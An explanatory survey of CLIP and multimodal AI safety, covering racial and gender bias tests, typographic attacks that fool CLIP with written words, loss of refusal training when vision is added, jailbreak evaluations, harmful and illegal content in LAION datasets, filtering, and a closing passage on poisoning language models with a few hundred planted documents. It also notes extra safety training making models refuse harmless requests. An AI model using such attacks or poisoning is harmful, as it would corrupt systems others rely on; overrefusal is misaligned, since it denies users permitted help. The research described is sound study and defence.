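GPT-3 learned from text alone, but in January 2021 OpenAI published CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), a network that learns from pictures and the text people attach to them. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff et al., 2025) lists image search, image generators and chat models that accept pictures among the systems since built on CLIP. A fault in CLIP can therefore affect many other products.

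Researchers had found faults in multimodal networks before 2021. *A Review on Explainability in Multimodal Deep Neural Nets* (Joshi, Walambe and Kotecha, 2021) describes models that answered questions about a picture from cues in the question, making little use of the picture. But most of those models did one task each, while OpenAI's CLIP could sort pictures into any categories a user could name. Close study of the safety of such general multimodal networks appears to have begun in 2021, when OpenAI's staff tested CLIP.

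### How CLIP matches pictures with captions

CLIP consists of two neural networks called encoders, one for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Both encoders produce embeddings of the same length, so a program can measure how similar an image is to a piece of text by taking the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The cosine is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

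OpenAI used about 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. In contrastive training, the network learns to match each image with its own caption and not with others. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and compares every image with every caption, which gives a table of N × N similarities. CLIP multiplies each one by a number that it also learns. Write sᵢⱼ for the result for image i and caption j. The loss is

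L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ ln( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) + ln( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ) ]

The first fraction is the probability CLIP gives to the right caption for image i, and the second is the probability it gives to the right image for caption i. Suppose a batch has three pairs with these values:

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a cat on a sofa" | "a red apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the dog | 4 | 1 | 0 |
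| Photo of the cat | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Photo of the apple | 0 | 1 | 3 |

For the photo of the cat, the probability of the right caption is exp(3) / (exp(2) + exp(3) + exp(0)), or 20.1/28.5, which is about 0.71. Its negative logarithm is 0.35. The dog and the apple give 0.07 and 0.17, so the average over the rows is 0.19. The same calculation down the columns gives 0.14, 0.24 and 0.09, with an average of 0.16. The loss is the mean of the two averages, about 0.18. The photo of the cat contributes the most because it also fits the dog caption fairly well. Training will lower that pair's score of 2 and raise the right caption's score of 3.

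If all nine values were equal, CLIP would be guessing among three options and the loss would be ln 3, or 1.10. In the real task, according to OpenAI's announcement *CLIP*, each image came with 32,768 candidate texts, so guessing would give a loss of 10.4. OpenAI had first tried to make the network predict captions word for word, but matching was 4 to 10 times more efficient in small and medium-sized experiments. The best version of CLIP trained on 256 GPUs for two weeks.

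To use CLIP as a classifier, a person writes the categories as captions, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the caption most similar to the image. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the categories. On ImageNet, it matched ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs on which ResNet-50 had trained. But OpenAI found CLIP only slightly better than guessing at counting objects or judging the distance to the nearest car.

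### Labels that users write themselves

The developer of an ordinary image classifier chooses its categories and can test them all before release, but CLIP's users choose their own labels, so nobody can test every set in advance. CLIP also ranks one label highest even if none of them fits the picture, because it only compares the labels it is given.

In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when some of the labels the model can choose from are insulting. They used 10,000 pictures from FairFace, a collection of face photographs balanced by race, gender and age. The ordinary labels were the seven FairFace race categories, each for men and for women. The researchers added four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person").

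CLIP gave 4.9% of the pictures a non-human label. The rates differed greatly by race:

| FairFace category | Non-human label | Crime-related label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

Pictures of Black people were the most likely to receive a non-human label, while pictures of White and Indian people were the most likely to receive a crime-related one. A single score for bias would have hidden this difference. Each picture gets only the label that fits it best, so a low rate may partly mean that the ordinary label for that group fits its pictures very well. Crime-related labels went to 16.5% of pictures of men and 9.8% of pictures of women.

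People aged 0 to 20 fared worst of any age group. About 14% of the pictures of them received a non-human label and about 18% a crime-related one. None of the ordinary labels described a child, so Agarwal and colleagues added the label "child" and ran the test again. OpenAI reports that the combined rate for this age group fell from 32.3% to 8.7%. For ages 10 to 19 it fell only from 29.5% to 14.7%, so most of the improvement was among younger children. The rate for people in their thirties hardly changed.

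A made-up example shows how adding one label can have this effect. Suppose a picture of a child has a value of 1.5 for "animal" and 1 for the best ordinary label. With only these two options, the probability of "animal" is e^1.5/(e^1.5 + e^1), or 0.62. If the user adds "child" and its value is 3, the probability of "animal" drops to 0.16. The picture's value for "animal" is still 1.5, so the new label hides the association without removing it, and the next user may not think to add it.

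The test is artificial, since few people would offer "gorilla" as a label for faces. Agarwal and colleagues chose terms with a high potential to cause harm and describe their experiments as far from comprehensive. But a seller of security cameras might want the label "suspicious person". The choice of labels now partly specifies what a system should do, as the objective function did in 2016. It is a short description of what someone wants and can omit something important, and the person who writes it may know nothing about machine learning.

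The cutoff for accepting a label also matters, because a developer who checked only CLIP's top label would have missed most of the gender differences in its labels. The researchers showed CLIP photographs of members of the US Congress, with 300 occupations as labels, and counted every label whose probability exceeded a cutoff. At 4%, the most probable labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. With labels from commercial image-recognition services, CLIP attached words about hair more often to women, and "executive" and "doctor" more often to men.

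Agarwal and colleagues also worried about surveillance. Anyone can write people's names as labels, so they tested CLIP on photographs of celebrities. The largest version picked the right name out of 100 in 59.2% of cases and out of 1,000 in 43.3%, although nobody had trained it to recognize faces. Commercial face recognition was much better, and celebrities have unusually many pictures online. But the researchers expected stronger models to need fewer pictures of a person to link a face to a name. They also thought that CLIP made niche forms of surveillance easier, because a user no longer has to collect training data for each one. Their evidence for this was indirect, as they didn't study anyone who had built such a system.

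### Associations inside the network

Tests with labels find only the associations that someone thinks to test. In March 2021, Goh, Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, which looks for associations inside CLIP's image encoder. A neuron is a single unit of the network, and its activation is the number it produces for a given picture. For each neuron, the researchers collected the pictures that activated it most strongly and used optimization to generate artificial pictures that would activate it even more.

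In 2005, neuroscientists described a neuron in a human brain that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. Researchers studying CLIP compared this neuron to similar ones they found in the network. One responded to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him, spiders and a picture of the word "spider". An older image classifier had a neuron for human faces that barely responded to drawings of faces and did not respond to text. The researchers could interpret 76% of a sample of 50 CLIP neurons (95% confidence interval: 64% to 88%).

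Captions may explain why such neurons arise. A photograph of a politician at a microphone is hard to match with its caption unless the network can identify the speaker and connect them with related subjects. The researchers found a neuron for Donald Trump in every version of CLIP they examined. It responded more weakly to his associates, such as Mike Pence, and its activation was negative for pictures of Martin Luther King Jr. and of rainbow flags. Other neurons responded to emotions, art styles and regions of the world.

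Some of the associations were troubling. One neuron responded to pictures of the words "terrorism" and "attack" and also to "Islam" and "Muslim". To check whether the association was limited to that neuron, Goh and colleagues compared the whole layer's activations for pictures of single words, after subtracting the average for 10,000 words. Apart from words that contain "terror", the closest match to "terrorist" was "Muslims", with a cosine similarity of 0.52. A neuron for immigration responded to Latin America. OpenAI also reported a neuron that fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas, the same confusion as in Google's photo software several years earlier.

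A neuron with a bad association does not prove that the network treats people unfairly. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* points out that a neuron for hate speech could help CLIP match a hateful picture with a caption that refutes it. But the paper also traced which neurons CLIP uses to connect pictures with descriptions of emotions, and found that "pressured" drew on a neuron for Asian culture and "confident" on one for being overweight. These associations evidently affect what CLIP does, though the study did not measure how often they lead to wrong or unfair results.

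Looking at a neuron's strongest responses can also mislead. A neuron for East Africa fired most strongly for flags and country names, but its far more common medium-strength responses were mostly to people's ethnicity. Some abilities seem to have no neuron of their own. CLIP could often recognize that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, yet OpenAI found no San Francisco neuron. A search through single neurons can therefore reveal an association but cannot rule one out. Gabriel Goh was still encouraged, and told Fortune (2021) that neural networks may be "not as incomprehensible as we might think".

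### Written words that override the picture

A neuron that responds to both a thing and its written name can lead the network to mistake the name for the thing. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes OpenAI's best-known demonstration, in which CLIP classified an apple as an iPod because a handwritten note on it said "iPod". OpenAI's researchers call this a typographic attack. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, suggested the experiment after noticing that the network was learning to read. Text in a picture is often a good clue to the caption, so CLIP learned to read even though nobody had set out to teach it.

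The researchers measured how often the error occurs by printing a word eight times across each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Without the added text, a classifier built on CLIP identified 74.2% of the photographs correctly. With "trash" added, it reported a waste container in 95.4% of cases, and with "shark", a great white shark in 62.2%. Three dollar signs led it to report a piggy bank in 36.4%, because one neuron responded to both piggy banks and words about prices. Each of these labels changed less than 9% of the picture. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* compares the effect to the Stroop test, in which people take longer to name the color of a word that spells a different color, though CLIP made more errors rather than taking longer.

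Szegedy and colleagues had needed a computer to work out their imperceptible changes to images. A written label is easier to notice, but making one takes only a pen. Labels can also appear by accident, as when a photograph includes a shop sign or a printed T-shirt.

Hufe and colleagues looked for the parts of CLIP that carry information about written words. They studied versions whose image encoder is a transformer, which divides a picture into patches and collects information from them in a summary token that becomes the embedding. Components called attention heads control how much the summary token takes from each patch. They trained simple classifiers on the summary token after every layer. Information about the object in the picture built up gradually, but information about the written word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the classifiers identified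 the word with more than 99% accuracy in every model tested, from small to very large.

Their defence, Dyslexify, switches off the heads responsible:

1. For each head, compute the share of its attention to patches that goes to those containing text, and rank the heads by this share.
2. Starting from the top, set a head's contribution to the summary token to zero, and keep this change if it improves accuracy on pictures with misleading words.
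3. Stop when accuracy on ordinary pictures has fallen by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row have brought no improvement.

The procedure needed no further training and switched off at most about 10% of the heads. On 100 ImageNet categories with misleading words added, it raised accuracy by up to 22.06 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by less than one point. The gain reached 31 points on some other collections. The largest loss was 1.74 points, on a test of aircraft types. Hufe and colleagues also manipulated the attention of these heads directly. The more the heads attended to the patches, the more often the model classified the image by the written word, which is good evidence that these heads cause the error.

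Hufe and colleagues also tested the method on a medical model that classifies skin lesions, where a stray label on an image should not affect the diagnosis. Other uses depend on reading text. OpenAI found that CLIP was competitive at detecting hateful memes, whose meaning often lies in the words. Hufe and colleagues therefore recommend their models only where the risk from misleading text outweighs the benefit of reading it.

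### Whether scale made image models robust

An image classifier is brittle if its accuracy falls sharply when the pictures change in ways that would not trouble a person. In this respect CLIP seemed to be a large improvement. OpenAI compared it with ResNet-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, which had learned from labelled ImageNet photographs. The two networks had the same accuracy on ImageNet itself, so any gap on other pictures would reflect how well they coped with change:

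| Test pictures | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| New photographs collected in the same way | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| Household objects at unusual angles | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Photographs selected for difficulty | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The last row exaggerates the difference. That test includes only pictures that a ResNet-50 had got wrong, so a similar network was bound to do badly. CLIP could score higher on the collections of renditions and difficult photographs than on ImageNet because they have fewer categories. The gaps on sketches and household objects are still very large.

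OpenAI suspected that ordinary classifiers get inflated scores by learning whatever works on one benchmark. When its researchers fitted a classifier on top of CLIP's features using ImageNet's labelled examples, accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10%, but average accuracy on seven other datasets did not improve. OpenAI concluded that zero-shot tests are more representative of what a network can do.

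This experiment shows that training on ImageNet's examples did not produce robustness, but it does not show where CLIP's robustness came from. CLIP differed from ResNet-101 in the size and variety of its data, its use of language and its loss. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these causes in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*. They recovered the original captions of several hundred thousand ImageNet photographs and trained a CLIP-style network on them. This network was no more robust than an ordinary classifier with the same accuracy on ImageNet. Language, contrastive training and the number of pictures therefore contributed little on their own. The main cause was the greater diversity of CLIP's training data.

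Later work found that more diverse training data does not always help. In *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), Nguyen and colleagues compared six sources of images and captions. Each source made networks robust to different kinds of change, and training on a mixture could make them less robust than training on the best source alone.

Another, less flattering explanation is that the training data already contained pictures like those in the tests. For *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the pictures that most closely resembled the test pictures from a large web collection. A network trained on the rest still did well, so close copies were not the main cause. But the collection still contained plenty of other sketches and cartoons. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan and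 colleagues trained networks only on web photographs, with no drawings or paintings. These networks did much worse on renditions, which led the researchers to call the robustness from web-scale data largely an illusion.

"Illusion" seems too strong a word from the point of view of users, who benefit if a network recognizes sketches, whatever the reason. The reason matters more for safety. Sketches were a familiar kind of picture for CLIP but not for ResNet-101, so the distributional shift that worried Amodei and colleagues had become rarer but no less harmful when it occurred. CLIP identified only 88% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 99.75% for people, and OpenAI attributed this to a lack of such pictures in its training data. Scale helps to the extent that it adds new kinds of pictures, but it did not stop written words from misleading CLIP, since Hufe and colleagues found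 the same weakness in models of every size.

### Chat models that accept images

Developers commonly build a chat model that accepts images by joining an image encoder, often a version of CLIP, to an existing language model. A small network converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can process like tokens. Developers then train the combined model on pictures with questions and answers. The language model has usually already had safety training, through RLHF or similar methods, to make it refuse harmful requests. Nearly all of that training used text, and researchers have asked how much of its effect remains in the combined model.

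In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, presented in 2025, Lee, Kim and colleagues found that training language models to process images made them less safe, even when the training data contained nothing harmful. Further safety training recovered part of the loss, but the models then also refused some harmless requests. The two kinds of training pulled the parameters in different directions. The researchers got better results by training one model for vision and another for safety, then combining their parameters.

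Zong, Bohdal and colleagues had been more optimistic about repairs. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024), they also found that adding vision weakened safety training, and they traced some of the damage to harmful examples in the data. Training the models on a small collection of safe and unsafe pictures with suitable answers made them much safer and hardly affected their helpfulness. Both teams found that the damage occurs and that developers can reduce it, but they differed on how much helpfulness was lost. The difference may come partly from how each team measured helpfulness, since ordinary tests of ability contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous.

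Some of the loss of safety in models that add vision probably comes from any extra training, since Qi and colleagues (2023) showed that further training on harmless text can also weaken a language model's refusals. But in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024), Liu, Shang and colleagues found evidence of an effect specific to images. They suspected that an image shifts the values inside the language model away from the range in which its safety training took place, and tested this by correcting the shift while the model was running, without changing its parameters. For LLaVA-7B, an openly available chat model, the share of unsafe answers to requests with images fell from 61.53% to as little as 3.15%. The model had evidently kept much of its safety training, but the images had prevented it from taking effect.

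*MSTS*, a January 2025 evaluation by Röttger and colleagues, tested models with 400 requests in 40 categories of hazard. Each request combined text and a picture that were dangerous only together. For instance, asking whether to drink something may be harmless, but not when the picture shows a bottle of bleach. Several openly available models gave unsafe answers. Models were safer when given the same requests in text alone, which supports the view that safety training on text does not transfer fully to pictures. Some models were safe only because they failed to understand the request. A more capable successor would lose that protection, so better vision could make a model less safe unless its safety training also improved.

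In January 2026 Ma and colleagues published *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL*, which also covers several other models. The models generally did well on standard safety tests but became much less safe when testers tried to evade their safeguards, both with text alone and with images. Vision therefore cannot be the only cause of the weakness. Ma and colleagues compared finished products, so they could not show how safe the same models would have been without vision. Lee and colleagues could make that comparison because they had access to the models before and after vision was added, which outside researchers rarely have for the largest commercial models.

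## Harmful content in web-scale image and text datasets

CLIP's robustness came largely from the diversity of its web training data, but the web also contains pornography, racist abuse, illegal images and private documents. OpenAI never published the 400 million image-text pairs it used, so outsiders could not check how much of this material was in them. In 2021 LAION, a non-profit organization, released an open dataset of about the same size. Much of the evidence about harmful content in web-scale training data comes from studies of LAION's datasets.

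### How web pages become training data

People wrote captions specifically for earlier datasets of captioned images, such as Microsoft's COCO, which has 330,000 images with five captions each. Web-scale datasets instead use alt-text, the description that a web page can include for screen readers and for browsers that cannot display the image. Much alt-text is poor. Some page authors enter a file name, and others choose words to attract search engines.

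Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, describe how they built their dataset from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages:

1. They extracted the address and alt-text of every image that had alt-text, and downloaded the image.
2. They dropped a pair if the alt-text had fewer than five characters or the image file was smaller than 5 kilobytes.
3. They removed duplicates by comparing addresses and alt-text.
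4. They ran OpenAI's CLIP on each pair and dropped it if the cosine similarity between image and text was below 0.3.
5. They used CLIP's embeddings again to look for illegal content.

About 413 million pairs remained. LAION published the web addresses, captions and scores but not the images, so users have to download each image from its original site.

*Who's in and who's out* (2024) reports that filtering with CLIP scores cut the next dataset, LAION-5B, from 50 billion image-text pairs to 5.85 billion. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI had instead searched for text that matched about 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each, which stopped common subjects from crowding out the rest. Schuhmann and colleagues do not list a similar step.

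People chose the cutoff of 0.3 by inspecting examples, but nobody looked through the dataset itself. At one second per pair, one person would need about 57 working years to look through LAION-400M and about 800 to look through LAION-5B. LAION estimated that it could add a billion pairs for $5,000. Paying someone the US minimum wage to look at each of those pairs for one second would cost about $2 million.

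### The 2021 audit of LAION-400M

Within weeks of the release, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, reported what they had found in it. They started with LAION's public search page, where ordinary words such as "aunty", "nun" and "Latina" brought up pornographic images, some of them of rape. The page used CLIP to rank its results, so CLIP might have been at fault as well as the dataset. To check, the auditors searched the captions directly. They counted the pairs whose caption or web address also contained one of seven terms that suggest sexual content, then looked at how LAION's own automatic tag had classified those pairs:

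| Word in caption | Pairs | Pairs with a sexual term | Of these, tagged as sexual by LAION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 11,782 (34%) | 164 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16%) | 273 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28%) | 918 |

The two measures disagree widely, and neither is reliable. The auditors' list included "hot" and "adult", and if their program matched parts of words, "hot" would also have caught "photo" and "hotel". LAION's tag rated most of the "desi" pairs on the list as unlikely to be sexual. LAION reported that the tag flagged less than 1% of all images. Three words chosen for their bad results cannot refute that figure, but they show that an average over the whole dataset can mislead, because a model learns what "Latina" means mainly from captions that contain the word. Pornography could be rare overall and still make up a large part of those examples.

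The auditors also tested LAION's filter by giving CLIP a photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins with two captions they had written. The caption that called her an astronaut scored 0.28, and the one that called her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31. LAION's cutoff was 0.3, so its filter would have dropped the accurate caption and kept the false one. A factual caption for Barack Obama's official portrait also fell below the cutoff, while one that repeated the conspiracy theory that he was born in Kenya passed. These examples show that CLIP can score an offensive caption higher than an accurate one, but not how often it does. In its documentation for CLIP, OpenAI had ruled out any deployed use and advised against image search without thorough testing.

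Birhane and colleagues nevertheless recommended that LAION license the dataset for research only rather than withdraw it. Researchers had kept using other image collections long after their creators retracted them, and the private datasets of large companies, which outsiders could not examine, probably had the same faults.

### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied abuse of online services, reported a more serious discovery. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, found child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B. Developers had used parts of this dataset to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

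Thiel's main tool was hash matching. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Child-protection organizations keep lists of the hashes of known abuse images, so a researcher can check for matches without opening a picture. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* states that nobody on the team viewed abuse content and that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could. Thiel also used classifiers and searched for pictures similar to the known ones, which turned up images missing from the lists. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024), the search produced more than 3,000 suspected cases, of which outside experts had confirmed 1,008.

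LAION (2023) took its datasets offline the same day that reports appeared in the press. In August 2024, it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion image-text pairs (LAION, 2024). To make it, LAION compared its records with 16.2 million hashes from two child-protection organizations and further hashes from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links. LAION thinks more than half of these links were already dead.

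LAION's count of 2,236 links covers only material that its partners already knew about, and the kind of hash LAION used changes completely if someone resizes or re-saves an image, so LAION could have missed unknown images and altered copies. It therefore goes too far in calling the figure an upper bound and saying that it refutes claims of many thousands of such links. LAION also concluded that current filters alone are not reliable enough, and urged anyone who collects data from the web to use hash lists too.

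The links made up about 0.00004% of the dataset, too few to affect most measures of data quality, but every copy of this material is illegal and continues the abuse of a child. Cleaning the dataset does not change models already trained on it. Thiel's report advised companies to stop distributing such models where feasible, and PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) notes that Runway removed an early version of Stable Diffusion from a popular download site.

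### The claim that more data makes models more harmful

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, makes the best-known case against ever larger datasets, with a focus on text. It argues that a very large collection of web text is not necessarily diverse, because young men and people in rich countries write a disproportionate amount of it and harassment drives others away. Developers also collect more text than they can document, so nobody can trace a fault in a model to its source. Bender and colleagues compared a language model to a parrot because, in their view, it strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. They wanted developers to budget for documentation and collect only as much data as they could document. Two co-authors led Google's ethical AI team, and a dispute over Google's request to withdraw the paper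 ended with Gebru's departure from the company.

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg agreed with much of the paper but argued that most of the dangers came from language models in general, not from their size, because a small model trained on the same text would pick up the same prejudices. He also objected that the paper treated a political position as settled, when people disagree about whether a model should reflect language as it is used or as it ought to be. Other critics reject the parrot comparison and cite experiments in which networks appear to form internal models of what their data describe. The argument about data doesn't depend on that dispute, because a system that understood racist text could do at least as much harm as one that only repeated it.

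The LAION audits later turned part of the argument into something researchers could measure. Spelled out, the claim that more data makes models more harmful has five steps:

1. Web pages contain harmful text and images.
2. As a dataset grows, it takes in more of this material, perhaps even as a share of the whole.
3. A model that learns from the larger dataset forms stronger harmful associations.
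4. These associations affect what the model's users see.
5. Developers cannot remove the material or its effects at an acceptable cost.

Web pages contain harmful material, and collecting more of them does not cancel out caption errors that all skew the same way. Errors skew this way if, for example, most captions with a certain word come from pornographic sites. Supporters of large datasets argued that the far more numerous good captions would cancel out the bad ones. This belief, which Birhane and colleagues call "scale beats noise", is plausible if the errors are random.

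### Whether harmful content grows as a share

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. They sampled 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger one. A language classifier gave each caption separate probabilities of being hateful, targeted at a particular group and aggressive. They flagged captions for which any of the three exceeded 0.5, which came to 0.298% of the smaller sample and 0.344% of the larger one. The 95% confidence intervals (0.292–0.304% and 0.341–0.347%) do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

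The paper summarizes this as an increase of nearly 12%, which is the relative gap between the top of the first interval and the bottom of the second. The two central estimates differ by 15%, or 46 more such captions per 100,000 in the larger dataset. The total number of these captions rose from about 1.2 million to roughly 8 million, almost entirely because the second dataset was larger.

The two datasets also differed in more than size. LAION had lowered the CLIP cutoff from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger dataset, and Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the result. They suggest that LAION may also have drawn on worse parts of Common Crawl in its hurry to reach 5 billion pairs. Either way, the cause would be a decision about quality, and a developer could enlarge a dataset without making the same decision.

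The classifier adds more uncertainty. In one of the paper's examples, it rated a headline claiming that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants 90% likely to be hateful, though some readers would call it merely partisan. So few captions fail that even a low error rate matters. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless caption in 500, it would produce 200 of the 298 failures per 100,000 in the smaller dataset. There is less reason to expect such errors to be more common in the larger dataset, unless its harmless captions are of a different kind, so the small rise in the share is probably real. The audit is stronger evidence that growth doesn't dilute harmful text than that growth concentrates it.

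### Whether the harm reaches a model's outputs

The follow-up study, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024), tested 14 openly available CLIP models, some trained on LAION-400M and others on LAION-2B-en. Each model had to label photographs of 597 people with neutral expressions and identical grey T-shirts, choosing from eight labels: "human being" and the seven non-human and crime-related labels from OpenAI's test of CLIP.

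The effect of more data depended on the size of the model. These are the changes in the probability of the label "criminal" when the training data grew from 400 million to 2 billion pairs:

| Photographs | Smaller models (about 150 million parameters) | Larger model (428 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | −20% | +65% |
| Latino men | −47% | +69% |

The larger architecture labeled 77% of Black faces, 71% of Latin faces, 61% of White faces and 28% of Asian faces as "criminal". But the smaller models had very high rates to begin with, and one trained on LAION-400M gave the label to nearly every Black man. With more training data, models became less likely to misclassify people as apes or other animals.

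Mozilla Foundation (2024), which employed the lead researcher as an adviser, announced that larger datasets make models more likely to classify people of color as criminals. The study supports this only for the larger model design, and the evidence is weak. Three of the 14 models had that design, and only one of those was trained on the larger dataset. Birhane and colleagues could not control the number of training epochs or the batch size, and they accept that other labels or wording could easily reverse the results. "Human being" was the only neutral label, and few people caption a portrait "a photo of a human being", so the models may have assigned the insulting labels partly because there was no natural alternative. The large differences between racial groups are harder to explain this way, since the same labels were used for every photograph.

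Models trained on another large dataset did much better on the older problem of labelling people as non-human, so more data evidently did not make every racial error worse. *DataComp* (2023) collected a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, blurred the faces and filtered the pool in several ways. Its best models labelled at most 0.1% of faces in any group as non-human, far below the rate that OpenAI had found for Black people with CLIP. However, the same models still mistook 20.7% of Black men for women.

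People rarely see CLIP's labels, but they do see pictures from generators that use CLIP to interpret a request. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, studied impressions such as judging from a face whether someone looks trustworthy. They found that the size of the training dataset predicts how closely the structure of CLIP's biases resembles that of people's, and that versions of Stable Diffusion that use CLIP also show the biases. This study comes closest to connecting scale with outputs, and it suggests that models trained on more data reproduce human prejudice more faithfully. Companies can still intervene between the model and the user. Fortune (2023) reports that Google decided in 2022 not to release its image generator Imagen after an audit of the LAION data used to train it found pornography,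 racist slurs and harmful stereotypes.

Harmful associations clearly reach model outputs, and more data does not reliably remove them. It is still unclear whether more data generally makes them worse, because no study has varied the amount of data across many model sizes while holding the filter and training settings fixed.

### Filtering and its side effects

The size of a dataset would matter much less if developers could easily remove harmful material. In June 2022, OpenAI described how it had tried to do this for its image generator, DALL-E 2. It trained classifiers to recognize violent and sexual images and removed whatever they flagged. It accepted the loss of many harmless images because teaching a model something new later is easier than making it forget. To see what the filter did, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered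 data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version generated more men than women, while the filtered version generated almost only men.

The filter had disproportionately removed pictures of women, making the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" only 6% less frequent. OpenAI suspected that the web shows women in sexual contexts more often and that the classifiers themselves might also be biased. To compensate, it gave extra weight to the remaining pictures of the kinds that the filter had removed most, a method that can correct only losses that someone can detect. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, for example, the share of "woman" would have dropped from 50% to 47.8%, and counting each remaining picture of a woman about 1.09 times would restore the balance.

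CLIP filtering has similar drawbacks. *Who's in and who's out* found that it discarded data about LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates. A word list that blocks sexual terms may likewise remove pages on which gay people discuss their own lives. Filters also miss harmful material that appears in only one modality. In the larger LAION dataset, Birhane and colleagues found hateful captions on about 6% of the images that LAION's filter flagged as sexual. They also found them on 0.24% of the images it passed, including some images that looked entirely innocent. They recommend checking images and captions together, and giving users the raw scores so that each can set a suitable cutoff. The developer of a model for children's books might choose a much stricter one.

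Since 2025 researchers have also filtered training data to keep models from learning dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text on risky parts of biology before training language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did not learn the subject well even when the researchers later trained them on 300 million tokens about biological threats, and their other abilities showed no clear loss. Safety training added after a model's initial training usually fails after much less further training. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it in a request or if the model can search the web.

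Anthropic reported a smaller effect in August 2025. Its filter lowered a model's score on questions about weapons of mass destruction from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed about a third of the model's advantage over the 25% expected from guessing. In January 2026 Neil Rathi and Alec Radford published a test that used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents, and the method became more effective as models grew. Their largest filtered model handled medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. If the same trend holds for dangerous subjects, this kind of filtering may be more worthwhile for larger models.

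Prejudice is harder to filter out of training data than technical knowledge, because it is spread thinly through ordinary text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Kenneth Li and colleagues added text from the abusive online forum 4chan to the training data of small language models. The models produced more abuse at first, but they also formed a clearer internal representation of it, which let the researchers suppress it more effectively. Some harmful text in training data may therefore improve models that are later corrected in this way, but this reasoning does not extend to illegal images.

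### Deliberately corrupted data

Some harmful data may come from data poisoning, in which an attacker deliberately plants documents that teach a model a hidden fault. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that a few hundred corrupted documents were enough to produce a simple fault in language models of several sizes, up to 13 billion parameters. That number stayed roughly constant even though the larger models were trained on proportionally more clean text. This suggests that larger datasets are not safer, as they would be if an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data.

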